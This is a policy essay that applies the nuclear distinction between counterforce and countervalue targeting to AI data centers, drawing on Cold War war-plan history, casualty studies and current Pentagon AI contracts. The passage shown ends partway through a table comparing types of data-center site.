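# AI data centers as both military and civilian targets: what becomes of the nuclear distinction between counterforce and countervalue

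## What do counterforce, countervalue and AI compute mean?

Nuclear strategists divide targets into counterforce and countervalue. Counterforce targets are an enemy's means of fighting, above all its nuclear forces and the command posts that control them. Countervalue targets are what the enemy society values, which in nuclear strategy has meant cities, people and industry. AI data centers house the specialized chips on which companies and governments train and run AI systems. They can be both kinds of target at once, because armed forces, banks, payment systems and public services all depend on them.

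If a missile hits a data center that serves a defense ministry and a national payments network from the same halls early in a crisis, the government that depends on it can interpret the strike in two ways. It can see an attempt to disarm it, either by slowing its intelligence work before a larger attack or by keeping it from competing for the most capable AI. It can also see an attack on society, meant to stop wages and card payments until the government gives in. The damage looks the same either way, but the sensible response may differ. A government that thinks an enemy is disarming it has reason to use its forces before it loses them, while one that thinks an enemy is coercing it still has something to bargain over and probably some time to bargain.

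There is support for treating AI compute as either a counterforce or a countervalue target. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reported a retired general's warning that a shortage of compute would be "catastrophic". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Such sabotage makes sense only if losing compute would significantly weaken a state. In support of the countervalue reading, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimated that the biggest American technology companies would spend some $670 billion on compute clusters this year, about 2 percent of US GDP.

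After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian missiles and drones hit three Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted digital services to banks and payment platforms. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College interpret the attacks mostly as coercion, with Iran punishing important American companies and their regional customers and threatening further attacks.

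### What a data center does

A data center houses servers, networking equipment, and the power and cooling systems that keep them running. From outside it looks like a warehouse. It draws power from the local grid and usually has backup generators. Vogt and Kollars count more than ten thousand data centers worldwide, most of which store data and run ordinary software on general-purpose processors. AI data centers use densely packed graphics processors instead, and a single rack of these can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a conventional rack. "AI compute" usually means these specialized chips together with the data centers that house and power them.

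Developers use that compute for training and inference. Training produces an AI model and can occupy more than 100,000 graphics processors. Vogt and Kollars expect that a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. Inference runs the finished model each time a user asks it something, and they estimate that it needs about half the power of a training facility. The difference matters for interpreting an attack, because losing a training site delays a future model, while losing inference capacity interrupts services that civilians or soldiers are using that day.

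### Forces, cities and hostages

The best-known statement of counterforce is a speech that Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, gave at the University of Michigan in June 1962. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara (1962) said that if a major attack on NATO led to nuclear war, the main military objective should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population". The alliance would also keep a reserve that could survive even a massive surprise attack and still destroy the enemy's society "if driven to it". An opponent who understood this policy would have a strong incentive not to attack American cities.

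In *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1966) explained why an attacker might hold cities in reserve. He treated living Russians and intact Russian cities as potentially among America's most valuable assets in a war, because they could serve as hostages. If the attacker could destroy a city now or forty-eight hours from now, and the delay made no real difference to what the enemy's forces could do in the meantime, destroying it at once would throw away the main threat that might bring the enemy to terms. Schelling insisted that sparing cities to keep them at one's mercy was a separate policy from striking the enemy's forces to stop them from doing damage, and that each had to be justified on its own merits.

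The distinction between counterforce and countervalue rests on an older one between brute force and the power to hurt. Brute force can take, hold or disarm regardless of what the victim wants. The power to hurt works only through the victim's choices, so the victim must expect more pain and be able to avoid it by giving in. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* places the difference in the attacker's purpose as often as in the weapon. The same French casualties at Verdun would have been the result of brute force if the Germans wanted to remove French infantry as a military obstacle, and of coercion if they wanted to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unbearable to France.

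He allowed that motives can mix and that some acts do both. He also noticed that the same act can look different to people at different levels of a society. In 1940, Londoners experienced German bombs as pure violence, while Churchill's government saw them as a cause of inefficiency because they made people late for work. A strike on a mixed-use data center is inherently like this, because the ministry loses capacity and the bank's customers lose access to their money.

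Deterrence divides similarly into denial and punishment. Deterrence by denial works by making the enemy's project fail. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) gives the example of a defender who keeps lethal forces at or near the likely point of attack, strong enough to make the attacker's victory impossible or at least difficult. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs what the attacker would gain, as the United States did when it promised to devastate the Soviet Union in response to a surprise attack. Schelling remarked that a hundred million deaths in retaliation would do nothing to stop the attack itself.

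Speece (2026), in *Countervalue Reimagined*, associates counterforce with denying the enemy any benefit from using nuclear weapons, and countervalue with punishing the enemy for using them. Speece, a US Army officer writing in a personal capacity, also shows how unsettled the idea of "value" still is. In 1965 McNamara told Congress that the United States needed to be able to destroy a third of the Soviet population and more than two-thirds of the industry that supported its war effort. Speece thinks such measures fit today's China badly and proposes real estate prices instead, because he believes a ruler who depends on a wealthy elite fears for the elite's property. His proposal is contestable, and prices are at best a proxy for what a regime would hate to lose. But if apartment blocks can count as "value" because of their prices, it is hard to see why data centers could not.

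### What strategists used the distinction for

The distinction between counterforce and countervalue was most plainly useful for choosing targets, and therefore weapons. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) points out that an average aiming error of two or three miles may not matter against a large metropolitan area, but a missile buried under reinforced concrete may take several shots to destroy. A country that planned only to threaten cities could therefore use inaccurate weapons, while a country that meant to disarm its enemy needed accurate ones and had to know where its targets were. Actual nuclear target lists mixed the categories more than the theory suggests.

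McNamara also wanted a way to limit a nuclear war that had already begun. Before 1962, most people assumed that a general nuclear war would be all-out. He proposed that deterrence should continue during the war, with each side sparing the other's cities because it still had its own to lose.

Limits of this kind depend on escalation thresholds. If one side crosses a threshold, the other is expected to respond more widely or more violently. According to *Back to the Brink*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), escalation occurs when at least one other state considers that a change in behavior has crossed a threshold. In the Korean War, for example, the two sides fought furiously on the peninsula, but UN forces kept the war out of Chinese territory. Bombing across that border would have crossed a threshold.

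Peace movements said McNamara's plan made war acceptable, and military hardliners said it looked soft to the Soviets. Judging by Schelling's account, the strongest objection came from analysts who saw that the doctrine suited only the stronger power but needed the weaker one to reciprocate. A country with few missiles has none to spare for the enemy's silos, and threatening cities may be almost its only way to deter anyone. McNamara soon played the idea down and turned to "assured destruction", according to the introduction to a 2011 reprint, *McNamara's “No Cities” Speech*, though planning for less than all-out war continued.

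The distinction also gave governments a way to communicate during a war, when they might be unable to talk. The enemy could infer something about an attacker's intentions from which targets it hit and which it left alone. Schelling thought this mattered but doubted how well it would work, even though he was writing about missile bases and airfields, which have no civilian customers. He warned that a counterforce campaign would be noisy, would probably disrupt the enemy's command, and would look "somewhat ambiguous in its target selection" to the side under attack.

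### The paradox of crisis stability

If war comes, a strategy that spares cities should kill fewer people than one that destroys them, even though a large attack on military targets would also do great civilian damage. But Schelling (1960) suggested that weapons suited to striking cities might make war less likely. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, he argued that a weapon can be "more stabilizing and less aggressive" when its owner could use it to punish the enemy's population but not to fight the enemy's forces.

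He reasons that a country deters a surprise attack by being able to destroy the enemy even after absorbing the first blow. Weapons that the enemy might be able to destroy first are not enough. Two gunfighters in a Western can each kill the other, so each wants to draw first and suspects the other of being about to. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing early. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for this condition, in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

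A missile accurate enough to destroy enemy missiles in their silos is most valuable if its owner fires it before they launch. The enemy knows this and has a reason to fire even earlier. Each side therefore fears that the other will attempt a disarming strike, a counterforce strike meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate effectively. A missile that can only hit cities can't disarm the enemy, so it doesn't create the same reason to fire first. Schelling called a weapon of this sort "profoundly defensive". The balance it produces is an exchange of hostages, in which each side leaves its population within the other's reach as a pledge of good behavior.

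Adding weapons can also make a standoff safer. Schelling worked through a case in which each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground, and the defender wants 100 left to retaliate with.

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over one half | just over 200 |
| 400 | three quarters | more than 800 |
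| 800 | seven eighths | more than 2,400 |

One shot at each missile halves the defender's force, two shots at each leave a quarter, and three leave an eighth. To reduce a force of N missiles to 100, the attacker needs roughly N × log₂(N/100) shots, which grows faster than N itself. As Schelling said, the model is crude, because it assumes the attacker either fires everything at once or cannot see between salvos which missiles are already destroyed. But it shows why a small, exposed force is dangerous to its owner. McNamara made the same point at Ann Arbor when he said that allies' independent nuclear forces might invite a pre-emptive strike.

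No nuclear war has tested these ideas, so the argument rests on incentives and analogy. Schelling relied most on the analogy of 1914, when countries prepared for war by taking the same steps they would take to launch one, and stopping halfway was dangerous. He also thought that weapons do not divide neatly into those for striking first and those for retaliating, since most can do either, and that a ban on everything that might threaten the other side's forces could leave too little to retaliate with.

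The paradox also doesn't settle what to do once a war has started. Schelling argued that if the enemy is certain to fire all its weapons at civilians as fast as possible, the case for destroying those weapons at once is conclusive. But if the enemy would prefer to pause and negotiate, yet would fire its weapons rather than lose them on the ground, the case against attacking them is just as conclusive, because the attack would cause the launch. The attacker has to guess which kind of enemy it faces, while the enemy must infer the purpose of the attack.

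## Did nuclear planners ever keep weapons and society apart?

An enemy can infer the purpose of an attack only if a strike on its forces looks different from a strike on its society. Someone who doubts that AI compute poses a special problem could object that the two never looked different, because nuclear planners always planned to hit weapons and cities together. A data center that serves both an army and a bank would then not blur a distinction that had ever been clear. Declassified American war plans support much of this objection, but not all of it.

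### One plan for forces and cities

US officials considered separating military targets from urban and industrial ones before they wrote the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), the first comprehensive US plan for nuclear war. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes a 1958 study for President Eisenhower that assigned one weapon to every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. Eisenhower thought people could endure only so much devastation, and he asked for alternatives. A secret working group then compared an attack on mainly military targets, an attack on mainly urban and industrial ones, and an "optimum mix" of both. The group found shortcomings in attacking either kind of target alone and no major limitation in the mix, which Eisenhower approved in February 1960.

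The planners started with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. Many were so close together that 1,060 aim points covered them all. At full strength the force would have delivered more than 3,200 weapons, and its targets included at least 130 cities. Burr cites the writer Fred Kaplan's figure of 285 million dead, which is probably too low because the planners focused on blast damage and neglected mass fires.

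General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President Kennedy on the plan in September 1961. His text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), warned that Kennedy could order cities spared only at grave risk, because the planners had designed the attack to be executed as a whole. Lemnitzer also doubted that sparing cities would achieve much. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were already military, but many were near cities, and fallout would spread well beyond them. The Soviets might therefore be unable to tell a purely military attack from a total one, even if Washington told them which it was. Casualties would still run to many millions, so sparing cities had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

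Three months earlier, in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, Lemnitzer (1961) had agreed that planners should minimize destruction "not directly associated with the objectives of our attacks". But urban-industrial centers were among those objectives, so the principle did little to protect the people who lived in them.

Lemnitzer was defending a plan that leaders of the army, navy and marines had criticized as inflexible, which is a reason to discount his argument somewhat. But figures from McNamara's own department also support it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962), a preliminary table from February of that year, estimated the results of a Soviet first strike. If the Soviets hit military and urban-industrial targets, 75 million Americans would die. If they hit only military targets, with weapons that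 exploded on the ground, 56 million would. Four months later, McNamara proposed sparing cities. By these estimates, the policy might have saved 19 million American lives, which is a strong reason to adopt it, but a government that had just lost 56 million people might not have recognized the attack as restrained.

SIOP-62 appalled McNamara, but the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) reports that the first plan revised under him was still massively destructive. That plan included options to strike only military targets, but an insider quoted in the paper later called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". A decade later the plan still had five attack options. The smallest would have used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, the study that led to the reforms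 of 1974.

### Assured destruction as a rule for buying weapons

After playing down the no-cities idea, McNamara judged American forces by whether they could destroy Soviet society even after absorbing a first strike. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Pentagon thinking in this period puts the required destruction at 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of industry, a lower standard than the one he gave Congress in 1965. Pentagon analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads delivered in retaliation would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industrial capacity. The industrial threshold was therefore easier to meet than the population threshold, but even a force sized only to destroy industry would have killed tens of millions of people.

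McNamara used these percentages, which look like pure countervalue, to decide how many weapons to buy, not to choose their targets. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018) describes a Joint Staff review of June 1964, which shows that the war plan still combined nuclear forces, conventional forces and urban industry as targets. The retaliatory option was meant to remove the Soviet Union "from the category of a major industrial power" and to destroy it as a "viable" society. The war plan also targeted airfields and missiles while officials were explaining deterrence to Congress in terms of people and factories.

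### Targeting recovery

President Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), a new policy on planning for nuclear war, in January 1974. In *Nuclear Policy*, the memorandum recommending it, Kissinger argued that the Soviets could now destroy the United States even if the Americans struck first. He considered a strategy of winning through virtually unlimited nuclear exchanges increasingly irrational, and thought an enemy might not believe the United States would carry it out. He wanted limited options with clear boundaries, so that a president could try to end a war early. He kept the large attacks in case escalation got out of control, but they would now aim to keep the Soviet Union from returning quickly to major-power status, rather than at "wholesale destruction of Soviet military forces, people and industry".

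In April, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger turned the policy into instructions. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) required planners to inflict moderate damage on facilities making up about 70 percent of the war-supporting economic base of the Soviet Union and of China. It also required them to assign at least one weapon to an industrial facility in each of the top 250 Soviet and 125 Chinese urban areas, ranked by economic worth. Schlesinger disclaimed any intent to target the civilian population "per se" and ruled out homes as targets, but he acknowledged that the attacks might do substantial damage to both.

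The Office of the Secretary of Defense's follow-up *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* (January 1975) predicted that taking population off the target list would not materially change the total number of aim points. Earlier plans had targeted the urban labor force to some extent, and the study said the change could "reduce the moral onus" of American doctrine. But people lived beside the remaining political, economic and military targets, so there would still be substantial fatalities unless the Soviets or Chinese evacuated their cities.

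The 1974 reform went further in trying to make a military attack recognizable. One of its major options covered only military targets, and another added urban industry and political centers. In several smaller options, including one against Soviet nuclear forces, Schlesinger prohibited urban targets. He counted a target as urban if hitting it would cause moderate damage to 10 percent or more of the residential floor space in a city of at least 100,000 people. Planners could deviate in exceptional cases, if following the rule would seriously weaken an attack.

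Schlesinger also wanted options that spared the sensors and communications Soviet leaders would need to see what kind of attack was under way. On paper, this partly answered Lemnitzer's doubt. But the same equipment would let Soviet leaders launch their missiles before American warheads arrived, so the option against Soviet nuclear forces listed such sensors among its targets. A president would have had to choose between leaving Soviet leaders able to understand the attack and making them less able to respond. Planners could not choose an aim point that would disable one of the equipment's two functions and spare the other, although both functions were military in this case.

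According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), every later administration, Republican or Democratic, accepted the direction set in 1974. The 2013 US nuclear employment guidance also rules out intentional attacks on civilians. That commitment concerns what planners aim at, and the 1975 study shows how many people could die even if planners kept it.

### How many people would a strike on missile silos kill?

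Schlesinger's case for limited options depended on casualty estimates. If an attack on missile silos killed few civilians, a government could suffer that attack without concluding that its society was under attack. In March 1974 he told a Senate subcommittee that such a strike on the United States might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties. Senators asked for the calculations, and in September he returned with a figure of about 800,000 deaths. The Defense Department had assumed that one warhead would be used against each of 1,054 silos and that people would have extensive civil defenses and use them.

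Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review the work. The OTA's expert panel found the estimates substantially too low and said that the modeled attack was not designed to maximize damage to American missiles. In July 1975 the department produced new estimates, 7 to 23 times the old one. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, and Frank von Hippel recounted the dispute in *Limited Nuclear War*, published in Scientific American.

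| Attack modeled by the Defense Department | American deaths | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1974: one 1-megaton warhead per silo | about 0.8 million | not given |
| 1975: two 550-kiloton warheads per silo | 5.6 million | 42 percent |
| 1975: two 3-megaton warheads per silo | 18.3 million | 80 percent |
| 1975: two 1-megaton warheads per silo, plus bomber and submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57 percent |

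Most deaths from an attack on remote silos would come from fallout. An explosion near the surface melts or vaporizes thousands of tons of soil and rock, which mix with the radioactive products of the bomb. The debris rises about eight miles, and the larger particles fall within a day or so across hundreds of miles downwind.

Other things being equal, fallout deaths could be four times higher for surface bursts than for air bursts. The Defense Department considered the two about equally effective against silos, but an air burst needs more precise placement, so an attacker unsure of its weapons' accuracy had a reason to choose the deadlier surface burst.

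Wind mattered nearly as much. In one modeled attack, typical March winds produced three times as many casualties as typical June winds, mostly because they carried fallout over more densely populated areas.

A shelter's protection factor is the reciprocal of the fraction of radiation that gets through. The above-ground rooms of a single-story house have a factor of 3, and a fully buried basement may have 20 to 40. Halving the assumed factors raised estimated deaths by more than 50 percent. The department also assumed that people would stay in shelter for 30 days, which Drell and von Hippel thought highly unlikely at the existing level of preparation.

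Both physicists opposed the new silo-killing missiles, and they used the revised estimates to argue that no militarily useful strike could be limited in its effects. But the estimates came from the Defense Department itself. The heaviest attack on silos would have killed 18 million people and still left the country more than 200 missiles for retaliation.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) reviewed several government studies and put deaths from a major counterforce attack as high as 20 million. A newer study, cited in a note there, estimated 8 to 12 million American deaths without warning and 5 to 8 million with it. For an American attack on Soviet silos, one government analysis estimated 3.7 to 13.5 million deaths if most city dwellers found shelter, and 6.0 to 27.7 million if few did. The government studies generally counted only deaths in the first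 30 days, so they left out later deaths from cancer and economic collapse.

The OTA also found that the type of target could matter less than the way the attacker struck it. A full counterforce attack includes bomber and submarine bases, so it should kill more people than an attack on silos alone. But with small air bursts, favorable winds and some warning, a full attack could kill far fewer than a silo attack that used one large ground burst on each missile. *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*, a later Scientific American article, concluded that a large strike on strategic forces would be hard to distinguish from a deliberate attack on the population. Lemnitzer had used much the same point to defend striking everything at once, while the later critics used it to argue against preparing for limited counterforce war.

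### Industry in the middle

Industry never fit well into either counterforce or countervalue, because planners could target the same factory for different reasons. CINCPAC (1961), an operation plan of the US Pacific Command, called for enough destruction in urban-industrial centers to paralyze the economy and make the enemy incapable of continuing the war. By that reasoning, a steelworks is a means of fighting. McNamara counted it as something Soviet society could not bear to lose, and Schlesinger wanted to destroy it to slow the country's recovery.

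A factory's military value depends partly on how long the war lasts. Steel production matters a great deal in a war of several years, but much less in one that both sides fight with weapons they have already built. SIOP-62 covered only the initial attack. In a short nuclear war, then, destroying industry would mostly hurt the survivors, whatever reason the planners gave for targeting it.

The OTA imagined that each superpower's leaders ordered an attack on the other's oil refineries, using only ten missiles to do as much damage as possible to energy production, regardless of civilian casualties. The Soviet attack would have destroyed 64 percent of American refining capacity and killed about 5 million people. The American attack would have destroyed 73 percent of Soviet capacity and killed about 1 million. Despite doing similar damage to refining, the American attack would have killed far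 fewer people because Soviet refineries tended to be farther from homes and many of the American warheads were much smaller.

The OTA suggested that after such an attack, the United States might have to ban commuting by car, and Soviet factory workers might have to replace tractors that had no fuel. It could not predict whether the armed forces would need more or less petroleum. Refineries are probably the closest parallel in this older literature to mixed-use data centers, because a limited number of expensive sites supplies both soldiers and households.

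### Should the United States threaten value again?

The argument over whether to target society has reopened. In *Countervalue Reimagined*, Speece proposes ranking targets by real estate prices, starting from doubts about counterforce. He thinks its credibility will keep falling as adversaries expand and diversify their arsenals, unless the United States modernizes its nuclear force and industrial base. He also thinks that counting deaths has become a poor way to measure a threat. Russia has about 146 million people, compared with the Soviet Union's 241 million in 1965, and fewer large, dense cities. China's population is more urban and densely packed than America's, which makes it harder to design a proportionate response. He argues that using property values would allow smaller steps, some of them non-nuclear, since cyber operations or conventional attacks could also depress Chinese real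 estate.

Drell and von Hippel had earlier argued against silo-killing missiles. Like Schelling, they worried about crisis stability, and they thought such missiles might push the other side to launch on the first warning of attack. Their argument supports restraint in building counterforce weapons more than it supports Speece's new target list, but both positions rely on the threat to society for deterrence.

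Official policy is one obstacle to Speece's proposal. Much real estate is housing, which Schlesinger excluded as an objective target in 1974, and a plan to destroy homes for their value would be hard to reconcile with the 2013 disclaimer. Speece sets the legal and ethical questions aside. He admits that using the same ranking to allocate US missile defenses might mean protecting the Hamptons before the Bronx, which has fourteen times as many people, and he rejects that outcome.

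Kissinger's objection about credibility also applies. A government may not believe a threat against its society if carrying it out would expose the threatening country's own society to the same kind of attack. Speece's answer is to threaten smaller losses that fall more specifically on the ruling elite. This might work if the elite's property stood apart from everyone else's, but the most valuable districts of a large city are full of people.

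### Why the isolated silo still mattered

The skeptic is right about the effects of a large strike on nuclear forces. Officials and critics who studied such a strike closely repeatedly found that it would kill millions of civilians, whether or not they favored it.

The distinction held up better in what planners intended to hit. After 1974, they used it to decide which installations they could list as targets and to give presidents attack options that excluded cities. No one knows whether an enemy would have recognized in time that cities were not being targeted, or would have responded with restraint.

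The distinction between military and civilian targets also held for the missile silos themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that attacks on silos would cause relatively little civilian blast damage, while many bomber and submarine bases were near cities. A strike on Griffiss Air Force Base in New York would have put nearly 200,000 people at immediate risk. Fallout from an attack on silos could still kill civilians far away. Drell and von Hippel calculated that, with a 20-mile-an-hour wind, a heavy attack on the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri could kill people indoors as far away as the Illinois–Indiana border. But the silos held missiles and served no civilian customers, so an American president would have had little doubt about why the Soviets had aimed at them. If a warhead or a drone hits a data center that runs both military software and a payments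 system, no one can tell from the point of impact why the attacker aimed there.

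## What do data centers do for armed forces, for AI power and for civilian life?

The US armed forces own their missile silos, but they rent a growing part of their computing from companies that also serve banks, shops and government offices. Through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract, military organizations can buy storage, software and processing from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The contract is capped at $9 billion. By late 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages it, had counted more than $3.9 billion in orders, according to Perez, in *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*.

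The companies sell services for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. According to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*, the program's manager told a 2026 conference that most of the workload is at Impact Levels 5 and 6. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to secret.

It is less clear how far this work is physically separated from civilian work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* argues that JWCC depends on the same commercial power and servers as industry. *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (DVIDS, 2026) instead advertises private infrastructure and dedicated connections. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a cloud company can keep military servers in a separate locked hall that draws on the same substation and cooling plant as its civilian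 neighbors. The locked hall would keep a bank's staff away from military files, but a missile that hit the substation could still take the bank offline.

The Pentagon also has its own sites. Perez mentions ten data centers that the agency runs in the United States and overseas, and an in-house cloud called Stratus.

### Running a war

The Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best-documented case of AI in current operations. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and the software then ranks the aircraft or units that could strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what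 was possible before. That comparison is hard to check, because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and orders. But CSIS also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an army targeting cell of about 20 people matched one of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

Maven's users can also ask a large language model questions. Until this year that model was Claude, made by Anthropic, the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified networks. An intelligence official quoted by CSIS said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to produce lists of targets ranked by importance.

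Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, mostly helping people use Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage. Those tools are older than any large language model. If this account is right, destroying the chips that run Claude would slow American analysts but leave most of Maven working. Neither CSIS nor Defense One identifies the buildings where Maven or Claude runs.

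A contract dispute gave some idea of how losing an AI model would disrupt military work. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on February 27, the day before the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a six-month phase-out of Claude. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

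The change seems to have gone faster than that. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better. Michael had reason to understate the difficulty of the change, and contractors had reason to overstate it. The dispute is also an imperfect guide to the effects of an attack, because the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the alternatives.

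Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again rely on a single model. In May it announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and AWS, to put their technology on classified networks, according to an AFP report in TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that the department can run these models in secure clouds it already uses instead of building new infrastructure. Having several suppliers makes the armed forces less vulnerable to the loss of one, but it may also give an enemy more commercial companies whose data centers it can call military.

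A lot of military AI use is much more ordinary. By May, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which has 3 million potential users (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to...*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform on August 31 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). One official told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. Interrupting office work on GenAI.mil would probably hurt an army much as a similar interruption would hurt a large company.

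### Training the next models

Data centers may also affect which country has the better military AI in a few years. David Deptula, the retired general who warned of a "catastrophic" shortage of compute, argued in the Washington Post that armed forces need capacity to train AI on intelligence, logistics and targeting data, as Ma reported. But the models in the Pentagon's new agreements come largely from companies that also train them for commercial customers. A training campus might therefore affect the military balance even if no soldiers use it.

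How much the loss of a campus matters depends on how far ahead the next model would be and how quickly someone else could match it. Michael told reporters that the leading company changes every month, perhaps every week. If he is right, destroying one company's campus would do limited damage to American AI as a whole, as long as its competitors kept training. The loss would be much more serious if that company had a large lead, or if several companies depended on the same site.

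The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that the compute OpenAI uses grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. A company with one million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. Epoch AI also found that final training runs account for only a small fraction of what developers spend on compute for research and development, so an attack on a research cluster might ruin many experiments without stopping the development of any particular model.

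OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars describe plans for single sites of 7.2 gigawatts in Montana and 11 gigawatts in Texas. The Texas site would have nearly six times the power capacity of OpenAI's 2025 fleet.

### Intelligence and cyber operations

Intelligence agencies need computing because they collect far more data than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of Maxar's imagery. Software can scan the images first and flag some for people to check.

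Language models are useful in cyber operations because they can read and write code. An AI agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to the head of the development team, quoted in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role* reports that OpenAI has helped several European countries with cyber defense and given Ukraine tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

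Cyber work is especially hard to classify as military or civilian. The computation that finds a flaw in widely used software may be the same whether the flaw will be repaired or exploited, so an enemy that knew exactly what a model was computing might still not know whether the result would be used for defense or attack. Even a repair can protect both a hospital and an air base.

### What civilians would lose

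Cloud companies sell computing by region, a group of nearby data centers that customers can treat as one location. Many banks, retailers and public agencies run their software in these regions instead of keeping all their own servers. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a software fault at an AWS data center in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations on October 20, 2025. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, adds that aid organizations may depend on the same connections.

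A data center can serve both military and civilian users without doing any AI work. One in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah held salary data for the Iranian army and the Revolutionary Guards. After a strike on it in March, military pay was disrupted and the bank's online services failed, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*.

OpenAI alone serves around one billion people, by Epoch AI's count. Yet Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI chips at only 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the top five developers at probably less than half. Google, for example, rents many of its chips to other companies or uses them for its other products. An attacker that struck AI data centers in general to hurt a frontier laboratory would therefore mostly damage computing capacity that others use.

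Data centers also matter to the economy as investments, whatever they compute. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Some analysts expect this spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

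This year's spending is estimated to equal about 2 percent of US GDP. That figure is a better guide to how much wealth companies are putting into fixed buildings that an enemy can find on a map than to how much data centers add to US output. Some of the money pays for construction abroad, and much of the rest buys imported equipment, which GDP leaves out.

Stock markets could spread the damage further. Shares in the companies that build and supply data centers are priced partly on what investors expect AI to earn. If an attack convinced investors that nobody could protect such sites, people whose pensions hold those shares could lose money even if every service they used kept running. Any figure for that loss would be a guess, because the loss would depend on whether investors expected more attacks.

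### Four kinds of site

The consequences of an attack depend heavily on what kind of site it hits and on whether the work can go somewhere else.

| Site | Military use | Civilian use | How fast the work can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | Little immediate use; may produce models that armed forces adopt later | Develops future commercial models; few people depend on it day to day | Slowly, unless another cluster of similar size is free |
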